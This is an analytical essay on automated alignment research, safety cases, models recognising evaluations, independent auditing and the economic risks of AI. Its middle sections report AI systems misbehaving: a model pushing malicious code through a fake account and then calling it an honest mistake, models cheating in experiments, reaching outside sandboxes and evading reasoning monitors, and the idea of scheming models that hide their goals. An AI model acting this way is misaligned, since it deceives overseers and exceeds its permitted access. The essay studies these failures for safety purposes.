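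In the chapter "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework", models meet the drop-in standard but aren't yet dramatically superhuman, and people can still loosely follow what they do. By the end of the chapter, the developer must have completely solved the core problems of aligning much stronger systems. Bowman would also accept a complete solution to a related problem that is almost as hard, such as corrigibility (making an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down). Security must now withstand attacks by the most advanced states, possibly by cutting computers off from outside networks, which would make most researchers' jobs much harder. Developers must also assess almost every new advance as it comes, because a model might become dangerous between scheduled tests.

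"Life after TAI" begins when models are broadly superhuman. Bowman lists no tasks for this phase. He doubts that anyone could recover from a major mistake if the main safety problems are still open by then. He also hopes that legitimate public institutions will be making the big decisions.

Developers have to do "quite a good job" on alignment before human-level AI arrives, but they have to solve it "fully, perfectly" in the period that follows. Bowman warns that this period could end abruptly if AI research speeds up enough. The plan works only if AI systems do most of the alignment work in that period.

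It is also unclear which chapter the world is in now. Models in late 2026 can't replace most remote workers, so by that standard the world is still in the preparation chapter. But Bowman expected AI to speed up AI research very significantly in the homework chapter, and METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in pace suggests that this has begun. He predicted that the change would be gradual and somewhat ambiguous.

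### From OpenAI's team to the experiments of 2026

OpenAI made this milestone an official goal in July 2023. It set up a Superalignment team under Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and promised the team a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by then. The team had four years to work out how to control superintelligence, starting by building a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike complained publicly that safety had lost out to new products, and moved to Anthropic.

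The team didn't last long enough to show whether the idea would work. OpenAI still wants to automate research, but it is now targeting an AI researcher in general. 吕 reports that the company announced an automated research "intern" in September 2026 and aims to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. The intern is weakest at deciding what to do, and people often have to step in on tasks longer than four hours.

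Claude led 26% of AI research and development work at Anthropic in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that a person sets a high-level goal, Claude does most of the work, and people supervise and make the final decisions. No part of the work was fully autonomous. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) adds that Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model then graded the level of automation, so the figure isn't an independent measurement.

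None of these figures covers safety research separately. During one week in July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development went to safety. Counting only AI-driven work, the share was about 12%. The company notes that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share understates the effort. Even so, most of the automated labour is going to other work.

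Experiments give a better idea of what AI can do for safety when asked. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), nine copies of Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model as its teacher. The weak teacher stands in for people supervising an AI smarter than they are. A score of 0% means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and 100% means it reached its full potential. Two human researchers got to 23% in a week. After five more days and about $18,000, the Claude copies reached 97%.

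Their best method also worked on new mathematics tasks (94%) and partly on coding (47%). But it produced no statistically significant improvement when Anthropic tried it on one of its production models. Anthropic had also picked a problem with a single clear score, which most alignment problems don't have.

A later experiment covered ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). Anthropic found that Claude's methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score. On deception they closed 85% on average, while proposals from six experienced safety researchers closed 20%. The comparison wasn't fair, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while Claude made more than 150 attempts in one run.

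In the result most relevant to the milestone, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65% of the safety gap within 60 hours. Anthropic's normal alignment training, which produced the released version, closed 72%. If weaker systems can keep doing this for stronger ones, the strategy looks much more promising. But these scores cover only known failures, and nobody has a benchmark for kinds of misbehaviour that haven't been noticed yet.

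### Could AI do the whole job?

Carlsmith argues that trying to build an alignment MVP is better than trying to align superintelligence with human labour alone. Building the MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so people who could do the second could also do the first. Even if people could never align superintelligence by themselves, they might do it with the MVP's help. He also expects any AI able to take over to be able to do top-level alignment research, so someone will probably have suitable systems for at least a while before people lose control.

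A sceptic can reply that the experiments cover only the easy part. Carlsmith himself distinguishes between improving a clear metric, interpreting experiments as in ordinary science, and doing conceptual research, which relies mostly on thinking and argument. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, counts benchmark design as conceptual research, since someone has to decide what "aligned" means before an AI can raise the score. frmsaul (2026), in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, gives the example of judging whether a safety technique will still work on smarter models, which is hard to measure with a number.

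Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve the rest of the research. For instance, researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether an AI helps people find them. They could also keep recent results in string theory out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can reach those results with the AI's help. Methods that work in such trials might help people judge conceptual work on alignment.

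He is cautiously optimistic that building an alignment MVP won't require major conceptual advances, just as people might build an AI physicist without first doing much new physics. The comparison is helpful but a bit too optimistic, because experiments would eventually reveal errors in an AI physicist's theories, whereas a mistaken theory of alignment may look fine until someone uses it to build a superintelligence.

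### Would it be less dangerous?

A human-level system should be easier to contain than a superintelligence because people have a reasonable chance of understanding its plans. It also may not need the traits that make scheming likely. Carlsmith points out that an individual AI could do short, limited tasks in alignment research without caring about the field's long-term goal or knowing much about its own wider situation.

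Some people think that serious science requires more than this, and that an AI as good as the best scientists would scheme by default because it would have to plan far ahead, understand its own position and pursue long-term goals. Carlsmith doesn't find this obvious. In 2025 he thought that the models of the time were quite unlikely to be scheming, and that the first systems able to automate research would be similar if they came soon. If those systems did scheme, people might be able to detect it and train it away.

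As a last resort, people could use AIs they know to be scheming for work they can check very thoroughly, while blocking every route to escape. Carlsmith finds this frightening and would rather look for another plan first. This approach would suit experiments much better than conceptual arguments, where deliberate mistakes are harder to spot.

One human-level system is probably much less dangerous than a superintelligence. This safety advantage shrinks as a company runs more copies and lets them work together, which it would want to do to finish the research quickly.

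### How long would the stage last?

Genewein and colleagues don't know whether the changes AI brings will take months or decades. If each gain in ability requires several times more effective compute than the last, even tenfold yearly growth in effective compute would produce only steady progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, progress would be exponential. If AI systems also speed up AI research, progress could become faster than exponential for a time.

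Bowman assumes that substantially superhuman systems might follow within a few months or years. If the researchers run at 100 times human speed, each would get about eight years of thinking done in a month. But they would still have to wait for experiments to finish and compete for computers with the teams building the next model.

Lifland and his colleagues think making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. They don't believe people are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI help, and they call the companies' plans for such help "nebulous". This is why Plan A includes a long pause near human level.

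They have also modelled a milder rule that would make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using each improved model for AI research. It would delay the superhuman AI researcher by about two months and the top-expert-dominating AI by about three and a half to five. That would add very roughly two or three months between the two grades, which is useful but small if the job takes years. Carlsmith agrees that automated research doesn't remove the need for restraint, and thinks that trying to do it all frantically during an intelligence explosion would be extremely dangerous.

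### Can people check the work?

People rarely judge work by its content alone. Carlsmith gives the example of a detective who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because Bob doesn't seem able to invent such a good story. A superintelligence could invent one easily. Similarly, scientists trust a colleague's results partly because they know the colleague is trying to get things right, and they have much less evidence that an AI is.

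It helps that an alignment MVP only has to match top human experts, and people already judge work at that level. But experts in alignment disagree about which existing research is any good. Mistakes may also be more serious than in other fields. When a bug ruins a training run, the company can start again, but it might not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety case.

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), examine a plan in which AI agents build the safety case for each new generation of agents and gradually take over more of the research. People hand the research over once the agents outperform them at every relevant task. Bowkis and colleagues argue that under this plan people could accidentally deploy a misaligned superintelligence, even if none of the agents was scheming. Much of alignment research consists of "fuzzy" tasks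 that are hard to supervise, so the agents could honestly produce a safety assessment that is convincing but badly wrong.

Handover could also happen without a clear decision. *Preparing for Automated Alignment* warns that giving research to nearly human-level systems might seem fine at first and make people complacent, and people already aren't very good at catching errors in model outputs.

The best reply is that people can reach this milestone without handover. Carlsmith describes an arrangement in which AI research runs continuously while people evaluate the results and step in only when they find a problem. This would avoid much of the delay of approving every step. It still depends on people recognising problems, which they can do far better in experiments and proofs than in conceptual arguments. It would therefore make sense to let AI systems proceed with experiments and proofs without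 waiting for people, but to make them wait on questions of what to measure and when a system is safe enough.

Researchers also need to monitor the experiments themselves for cheating. In the April study, one copy of Claude noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the strong model to pick that answer. In the later experiment, an AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of them, because the model still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

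## How anyone could tell that a human-level system is safe

Anthropic's monitor could catch Claude cheating in the alignment experiments largely because Claude wrote down what it was doing. Relying on a human-level AI researcher requires evidence of safety that would hold even if the model did not reveal its intentions. No single method provides that evidence yet, so developers combine several.

### What the evidence consists of

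Behavioural tests put a model in a situation where it could do something wrong, to see whether it does. Tests can also reveal misbehaviour they weren't designed to find. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran seven models 122 times on simulated networks to measure their hacking skills. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI found 19 forbidden actions on the real internet across ten of these runs, and that Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, Mythos 5 couldn't solve the exercise by permitted means, so it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and used a fake account to press for its approval. When a reviewer objected, Mythos 5 called the problem an honest mistake and tried to add the code again. Nobody approved the code, and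 AISI found no real harm.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the situation in simulation to find out why this happened. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated people, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also often attacked in cases where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model reasons as if the setting were fake.

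Training audits look for the causes of bad behaviour. If a training process rewards answers that merely look good to the grader, it may teach a model to please graders instead of doing what users want. Apollo Research, which studies scheming, has seen signs of this in joint work with OpenAI. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that models could increasingly favour the grader's preferences over users' instructions as reinforcement learning (training by reward) went on. Auditors can also practise on models that researchers have deliberately trained to have hidden goals. Jordan Taylor, an AISI researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks auditors can usually find such goals today if the model is aware of having them. A goal that training produced by accident might be harder to find.

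Interpretability research studies the computations inside a model, so it could reveal information that doesn't appear in the model's output. A linear probe, one of the simple tools, is a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) found that probes on the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could separate test prompts from prompts in real use. This suggests that the model represents the difference internally, but not that the difference affects its behavior. In *The Checklist*, Bowman hoped that interpretability would eventually prove that a model has a certain safety property, which would be some of the best possible evidence.

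Incident records show what models have actually done, but they include only the incidents that a search finds. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other people's systems, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed some relevant transcripts, which staff found while preparing material for METR. Those transcripts contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first filter had flagged. This search found the same four cases and no others as serious. That result is reassuring, but it depends on Claude having reported its own misbehaviour accurately.

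### How a safety case combines it

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) contains a safety case for the company's models at the time. Its argument about misalignment has eight main claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. Others are that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model were misaligned. The case can therefore hold even if some of its claims are wrong, because a model with bad goals might still lack the skill or opportunity to do much damage.

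Anthropic supports the claim about unknown misalignment with four kinds of evidence. It considers hidden misalignment "unlikely" based on its experience with earlier models and its tests of the finished models, and "somewhat unlikely" based on experiments in which it designed training to produce bad behaviour and a review of how it trained these particular models. It considers hidden misalignment "very unlikely" based on all four together.

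That conclusion is reasonable if the four kinds of evidence would be misleading for different reasons. But if models can recognise tests and behave well in them, the good record of earlier models and the results of the new ones could be misleading for the same reason. Anthropic lists this among the limitations of its argument and says that evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test) may be more common than it believes. Bowman anticipated the problem in 2024 and wanted developers to write separate safety cases showing that their tests could still detect the dangers they were designed to detect.

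The *Risk Report* also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This may be a good way to catch errors, but it can't add much independent evidence about whether Claude is trustworthy.

### How much a passed test is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model hides bad goals, and wants to reduce this to 1%. The odds of hidden goals must fall from 1:4 to 1:99, a factor of 24.75. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence divides these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely a safe model is to produce that evidence than an unsafe one. The developer therefore needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 25.

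Suppose that 99% of safe models pass a test, but so do 90% of unsafe ones, because most of them detect that they are being tested and behave safely. The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.90, or 1.1, so a pass reduces the chance of hidden goals only from 20% to about 18.5%.

If the developer had many such tests and the results were independent, 34 passes would be enough. In practice the results would be strongly correlated, because an unsafe model that recognizes the first test as a test will probably recognize most of the others too. So 34 passes may be little more evidence than one.

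A failure would be much more informative. Unsafe models fail this test ten times as often as safe ones, so a failure raises the chance of hidden goals from 20% to about 71%. A test can therefore provide strong evidence that a model is unsafe when it fails, even if passing is almost no evidence that it is safe.

To reach 1% with a single test, the developer would need one that only about 4% of unsafe models could pass. The developer could instead combine different kinds of evidence. If a training audit, an interpretability study and a long record of real use were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 3, their combined ratio would be 27. This is the best argument for a safety case that uses many methods, but it depends heavily on the evidence being independent.

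### Greenblatt's argument

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in early 2025 that AI companies are unlikely to produce high-assurance safety cases if powerful AI comes soon. Such a case would be a thorough, auditable argument that a company imposes very little existential risk, perhaps less than 0.25% over its whole lifetime. He gave companies less than a 20% chance of producing one if, within four years, they built and used AI that outperforms top human experts.

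Security is part of the problem. Greenblatt thought a high-assurance case would require protecting the model's weights against the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He didn't expect any company to manage this in four years, particularly without crippling its productivity.

The other part is scheming. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 15% chance that the model's architecture, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and behavioural tests would all point towards safety. Even then, he might still put the chance of scheming at around 3%. Lowering that to 0.25% would take a further likelihood ratio of a little over 12:1 (he gives 13:1). This could come from more evidence that the model isn't scheming, or from an argument that it couldn't do serious harm if it were. But he thought there was perhaps a 40% chance that a competitive company couldn't achieve even a tenfold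 reduction in risk with safeguards it could afford.

Greenblatt also considered how much earlier AI systems could help. On optimistic assumptions, a company might have one year with AI that triples the rate of research and another with AI that multiplies it by ten. If it lost half the benefit to delays and other difficulties, it would gain about six years' worth of work. Five of those years would come from the more capable systems, which would need their own safety cases because they might sabotage the research. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on human-level AI to show that its successors are safe.

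His argument depends a lot on the 0.25% target. Greenblatt was sympathetic to a target of 1% and thought cases for 5% were more feasible. If the chance of scheming had fallen to 3%, scheming alone wouldn't rule out a 5% target, although the security problem would remain.

Whether a safety case convinces a reviewer also depends on how likely they thought scheming was to begin with, as Greenblatt acknowledged. A reviewer who thinks scheming is rare may find the case convincing, while one who thinks it is common may accept every experiment in it and still consider the risk far too high. They disagree about what AI training tends to produce, and no test of the finished model settles that. This disagreement matters less for modest claims. Anthropic's conclusion in 2026 that its existing models pose a low risk is much easier to defend than a claim that AI able to outperform the best human experts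 poses almost no risk.

### Models that recognise tests

AI models now commonly recognize when they are being evaluated. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. But it said so in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%, so someone who relied on what the model wrote would have thought evaluation awareness was falling.

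AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This is higher than the 80%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because suspecting a test is easier than identifying one correctly. A model that also suspected a test in all its real work would score 100% without being able to tell the difference, so it would have little opportunity to save its bad behaviour for real use. To interpret the 96%, people also need to know how often the model suspects a test during real use.

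Anthropic used interpretability to see whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects its behavior. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, the safety document that accompanied the model, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal state reviewed transcripts from an automated audit. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, with 6 or more meaning that the readings connected the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it had made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored 6 or more, up from 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

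As cheema complains, Anthropic says little or nothing about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Suspecting a test may make a model behave better, so that its results look too good, but it can also make the model look worse than it is. Mythos 5 might have been more careful in July if it hadn't convinced itself that its victims were simulated. Developers need to know the direction and size of the effect before they can correct for it.

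OpenAI has the same problem. The system card for GPT-6.2 Astra reports more signs that the model knew when it was being evaluated, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026), OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and uses AI agents to look for misbehaviour. Monitoring internal use is especially valuable because the tasks are real, so a model that correctly concludes it isn't being tested has no reason to adjust its behaviour for evaluators.

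Evaluation awareness also makes good test results harder to interpret. Anthropic tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a computing environment meant to contain them. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, while Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%. Better training may have caused this improvement. But Mythos 5.2 also said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected a test, so it may have behaved better partly because of that suspicion.

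Opus 5.5 left the sandbox in 3.3% of scenarios, almost the same rate as Mythos 5.2, although its awareness score in the audit was lower (36% against 43%). If awareness were the main reason for good behaviour, one might expect the sandbox rates to differ more. This is only weak evidence for the training explanation, because the sandbox rates and awareness scores come from different tests and several things changed between the models.

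AISI and Anthropic ran into a similar difficulty over the July incident. Both found that newer models behaved much better than Mythos 5 in comparable situations. According to XenoSpectrum, Anthropic suggested that improved alignment training might have contributed, while AISI couldn't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the evaluation.

More realistic tests would help. Nguyen and colleagues found that their probes correctly classified current safety evaluations as tests, so developers could use similar probes to discard the most artificial ones. Experts still disagree about how much staged temptations can show. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, based on 25 expert interviews, lists this as one of the main disputes. It concludes that existing oversight methods largely work for today's systems but rely on features that may not last, such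 as reasoning in readable text. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many such features were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

### Failures that stay hidden

Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the most dangerous failures may be the ones developers can't learn from. In an interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Luisa Rodriguez asked him why companies couldn't just fix problems as they came up, as OpenAI could after a recent security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Kokotajlo replied that a very capable model with bad goals might realise it was misaligned and hide this until it no longer needed to. Developers would then have no fast, reliable way to find out that something was wrong, and by the time the failure became obvious, it might be too late to correct.

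On the other hand, developers are unlikely to go straight from building harmless models to building a perfect deceiver. If training tends to produce scheming, weaker models should scheme first, and some should do it badly. Developers can look for these clumsy attempts and study what caused them. Mythos 5 was persistent and dishonest in July, but it left a long record of what it was doing. Taylor's personal view is that people can usually catch today's AIs when they deliberately do bad things.

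Gradual deployment provides another kind of evidence. A company could let a model run small experiments for months and check a sample of them in detail before trusting it with a whole research project. Good behavior is also harder to fake across a large body of ordinary work than in a few staged tests.

This evidence is good at ruling out models that are careless or that misbehave whenever they get a chance. It is much less good at ruling out a model that is waiting for a better opportunity to misbehave, because that model can have the same record as a safe one. But the history of weaker models still helps people estimate how likely their training methods are to produce a model that waits in this way. In the calculation above, it would justify starting from a lower figure than 20%.

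How much lower depends on how closely the next model resembles the last. Anthropic's *Risk Report* warns that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. The reply to Kokotajlo is fairly strong if models improve in small steps and people have time to study each one. But if automated research produces several generations of models in a few months, the oldest evidence may come from models very different from the current one, and people will have little time to gather more.

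### Who does the checking

The companies that hold most of this evidence also profit when it is read favourably. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that a team from METR now had access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members have company equipment and workspace. METR publishes its own conclusions, and Anthropic can't veto them, though it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

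METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But it disagreed about the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, saying the models might plausibly have crossed it.

METR may disclose when Anthropic has used its right to redact and whether important findings depend on the redacted material. In its assessment of research acceleration, METR also described the redacted evidence in general terms. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate reason because publishing such details could worsen the race.

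Companies can also choose not to involve a particular evaluator. In September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI. This was the first time the company had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026), *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Transluce has six weeks on site to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviours such as deception, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Apollo's team of six has four months to study whether models try to subvert efforts to align or control them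 or their successors, and whether any reasoning about doing so would be detectable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged employee-level access in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the programme doesn't meet that pledge. In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*). EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that other researchers fear the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

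Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This matters because finding nothing wrong in one stage of training doesn't show that the other stages are fine. Readers who don't know those limits could easily mistake a narrow audit for a finding that the whole system is safe.

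## A non-catastrophic economic transition: what the milestone consists of

An AI system could pass every audit, deserve to pass, and still put most of its users out of work. The economic milestone is to get through this without a catastrophe, and people use that word for at least four different things:

- Destitution, in which wages fall below what people need to live on and nothing replaces them.
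- Collapse, in which banks fail because people who lost their jobs can't repay their loans, or governments run out of money because they relied on taxing wages.
- Disempowerment, in which people may still have an income but lose their political influence, because states and companies no longer need their work.
- Exclusion, in which countries without an AI industry lose much of what they earned from the rest of the world and get no share of the new profits.

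These can happen separately. A government could feed everyone but ignore their views. A rich country could pay its own citizens generously while a garment worker in Bangladesh who loses her job to a robot gets nothing.

A transition could avoid all four and still be neither good nor fair. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025), an essay on what happens to ordinary people once AI can replace their labour, describes a relatively good outcome that resembles a richer, more unequal Norway. Everyone lives well, but people without capital can't change much, and a family might be powerful because an uncle once worked at OpenAI. Many people would dislike living there, but if they can still vote, they can tax inherited wealth. It is much harder to recover from a famine or from a government that has stopped counting votes.

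*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) compares the economic risks of AI with the first industrial revolution, when wages stagnated for 40 years. The workers who lived through it fared very badly, but later generations won higher wages and the vote. They had some bargaining power because factories couldn't run without them. Workers replaced by AI wouldn't have this advantage, so an unfair start might be harder to correct.

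### Is there enough money?

In a hypothetical economy that produces 100 units of income a year, workers get 60 and owners of capital get 40. AI then doubles output to 200, while labour's share falls from 60% to 20%. Workers now get 40, a third less than before, and owners get 160, four times as much. A government could make up the workers' loss of 20 by taxing capital income at 12.5%, and the owners would still have 140.

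The cost depends heavily on growth. If labour's share falls just as far but output grows less, the same promise to workers becomes much more expensive:

| Output after automation | Labour income | Capital income | Share of capital income needed to replace the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 160 | 12.5% |
| 120 | 24 | 96 | 37.5% |
| 100 | 20 | 80 | 50% |

Restoring labour's old 60% share would take half of capital income in every row. When output doubles, that is four times as much as it would take to maintain workers' old standard of living.

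The 12.5% is also a bit too low, because it counts some workers' gains against other workers' losses. Suppose the remaining 40 units of wages all go to people who earned 20 before, perhaps electricians and surgeons, and everyone else goes from earning 40 to earning nothing. Replacing that lost 40 takes 25% of capital income.

Mechanize's *Life after work* argues that most people can't lose their jobs to machines without a huge increase in output. The machines would still produce what people used to produce, and companies could then add many more machines. Mechanize wants to automate work, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but growth theory supports much of it. *Economic Growth Under Transformative AI*, a review of economic models, finds that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth and lower labour's share. Wages could rise or fall, since they depend on both.

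Wages could also rise and then fall. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) presents a simplified model in which wages grow for a while, then collapse before automation is complete. *The Intelligence Curse* quotes a forecast that gives roughly a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence level before 2045, and two in three before 2125.

The difficult period may come before the boom. *The Intelligence Curse* predicts that AI will automate office jobs first, while the explosive growth that could pay for a universal basic income (UBI), a regular payment to everyone, may require general-purpose robots. In between, the economy could be closer to the bottom row of the table than to the top. Many governments would also enter this period with high debts. In the United States, the Social Security fund will probably run out in 2033.

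Collapse seems most likely at this stage. A bank that issues a 25-year mortgage relies on the borrower having a salary for that long, so a bank holding thousands of these mortgages could fail even while AI companies are doing very well. Public budgets are also at risk. If the invented economy taxed wages at 30% and capital income at 15%, it would raise 24 units before automation. If output were still 100 after automation, it would raise only 18, just as many more people needed help. If output rose to 200, it would raise 36 at the same tax rates.

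Governments could raise new revenue with token taxes, which Irwin and colleagues propose as surcharges on the use of AI models at the point of sale. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (2025) examines whether AI profits alone could fund a basic income even if AI took every job it could and no new ones appeared. Funding it this way is easier when a few companies make large profits than when competition pushes prices down. But competition helps keep a few companies from becoming too powerful, so a policy that protects people from disempowerment could make it harder to pay them a basic income. Lower prices would partly offset this because people would need less money.

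### Would anyone have to share it?

Even a tax as low as 12.5% requires a government to pass it and keep it in place for decades. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that people could rely on this. They start from the claim that governments and markets serve people fairly well today, but not automatically. People influence them deliberately, by voting or by boycotting a company, and also without trying, because governments and companies depend on people. They think this unintended influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

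If AI does the work, people have less influence as workers and as consumers. A strike doesn't threaten an employer who can replace the strikers with AI, and a boycott by people with little money is only a small threat. Firms that profit from automation can then spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion, so people lose political power as well as economic power. On this argument, people end up unable to command resources or affect decisions.

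In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people remain rich but control an ever smaller part of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet their basic needs because AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials. A fixed basic income might not prevent this. If rent and food became much more expensive, an income that was once generous could leave people destitute, even in a booming economy.

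AI would very likely weaken strikes, but it's much less certain that elections would then stop working. *The Intelligence Curse* tries to support the second claim with the history of oil states. It argues that powerful people and organisations invest in others because they expect taxes, profits or help staying in power. A government funded by oil doesn't need an educated population to tax, so it has less reason to build schools. AI could give governments and companies the same kind of income on a much larger scale.

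Oil states can differ widely in how their people fare, as Oman and Equatorial Guinea show. Both were desperately poor when their long-serving autocrats took over in the 1970s, and both later had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's small circle kept the wealth. Rulers who don't need to tax their people may neglect them, but don't always. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute much of the difference to how much a ruler feared revolt. Drago and Laine reply that rulers with AI surveillance and armed drones would have less reason to fear it.

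Norway is the best counterexample. It found oil after it had built a stable democracy with honest officials and working courts, and its oil fund now holds more than $300,000 per citizen. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies avoided this. Drago and Laine mostly take Norway as a warning that few countries could copy it. That reading is incomplete, because the same evidence suggests that voting and law can survive when a government gets its money from sources other than its citizens.

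## How anyone could tell whether the economy is coping

A government can keep holding elections long after it has stopped worrying about losing them, so continued voting doesn't show that people still have influence. Destitution, collapse and exclusion can also be well advanced before anyone is sure of them. Governments need figures that change early enough to act on, and no single figure covers all four dangers.

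### What to measure

The most direct indicator of destitution is the real income of the poorest tenth of households, which is their income adjusted for prices. In the US, this figure comes out very late, because the Census Bureau asks households each spring about their income in the previous calendar year and publishes the results in September. A loss of income in January 2027 wouldn't show up until September 2028. The figure also misses a lot of hardship. An accountant who loses her job and ends up stacking shelves may lose half her income and still not fall into the poorest tenth. The price adjustment can mislead too. If average prices rise by 2% but rent and food, which take up most of a poor family's budget, rise by 8%, a family whose income grows by 4% will appear 2% better off when it is almost 4% worse off.

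To detect a collapse, governments can watch the tax base. Employers pay wage taxes soon after each payday, so a finance ministry can notice a fall within weeks. Total revenue is less reliable, because a boom in AI shares brings in capital gains tax that can hide the loss until the shares fall. AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* (2026) warns that revenue could fall by a double-digit percentage if growth shifts from labour to capital, which governments usually tax more lightly. Officials should therefore track wage taxes separately, along with missed mortgage payments, which give some warning of trouble at the banks.

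Disempowerment is harder to measure. Labour's share of income, roughly employees' total pay divided by national income, shows how much the economy still depends on people. Statisticians publish it quarterly but revise it for years. In a recession it can rise while people are losing their jobs, because profits often fall faster than wages. It also counts an AI researcher on $10 million a year the same as 200 nurses on $50,000. Concentration of AI ownership is closer to what matters, but private companies disclose little about their owners. Owning shares also doesn't guarantee influence, since a pension fund may hold AI shares for millions of savers who have no influence over the company.

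The obvious measure of exclusion is what countries without an AI industry earn from abroad. The Philippine outsourcing industry, for example, took in $40 billion in 2025. But revenue can stay high while workers lose out. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, reported in July that the industry's export revenue was still rising while its employment growth slowed.

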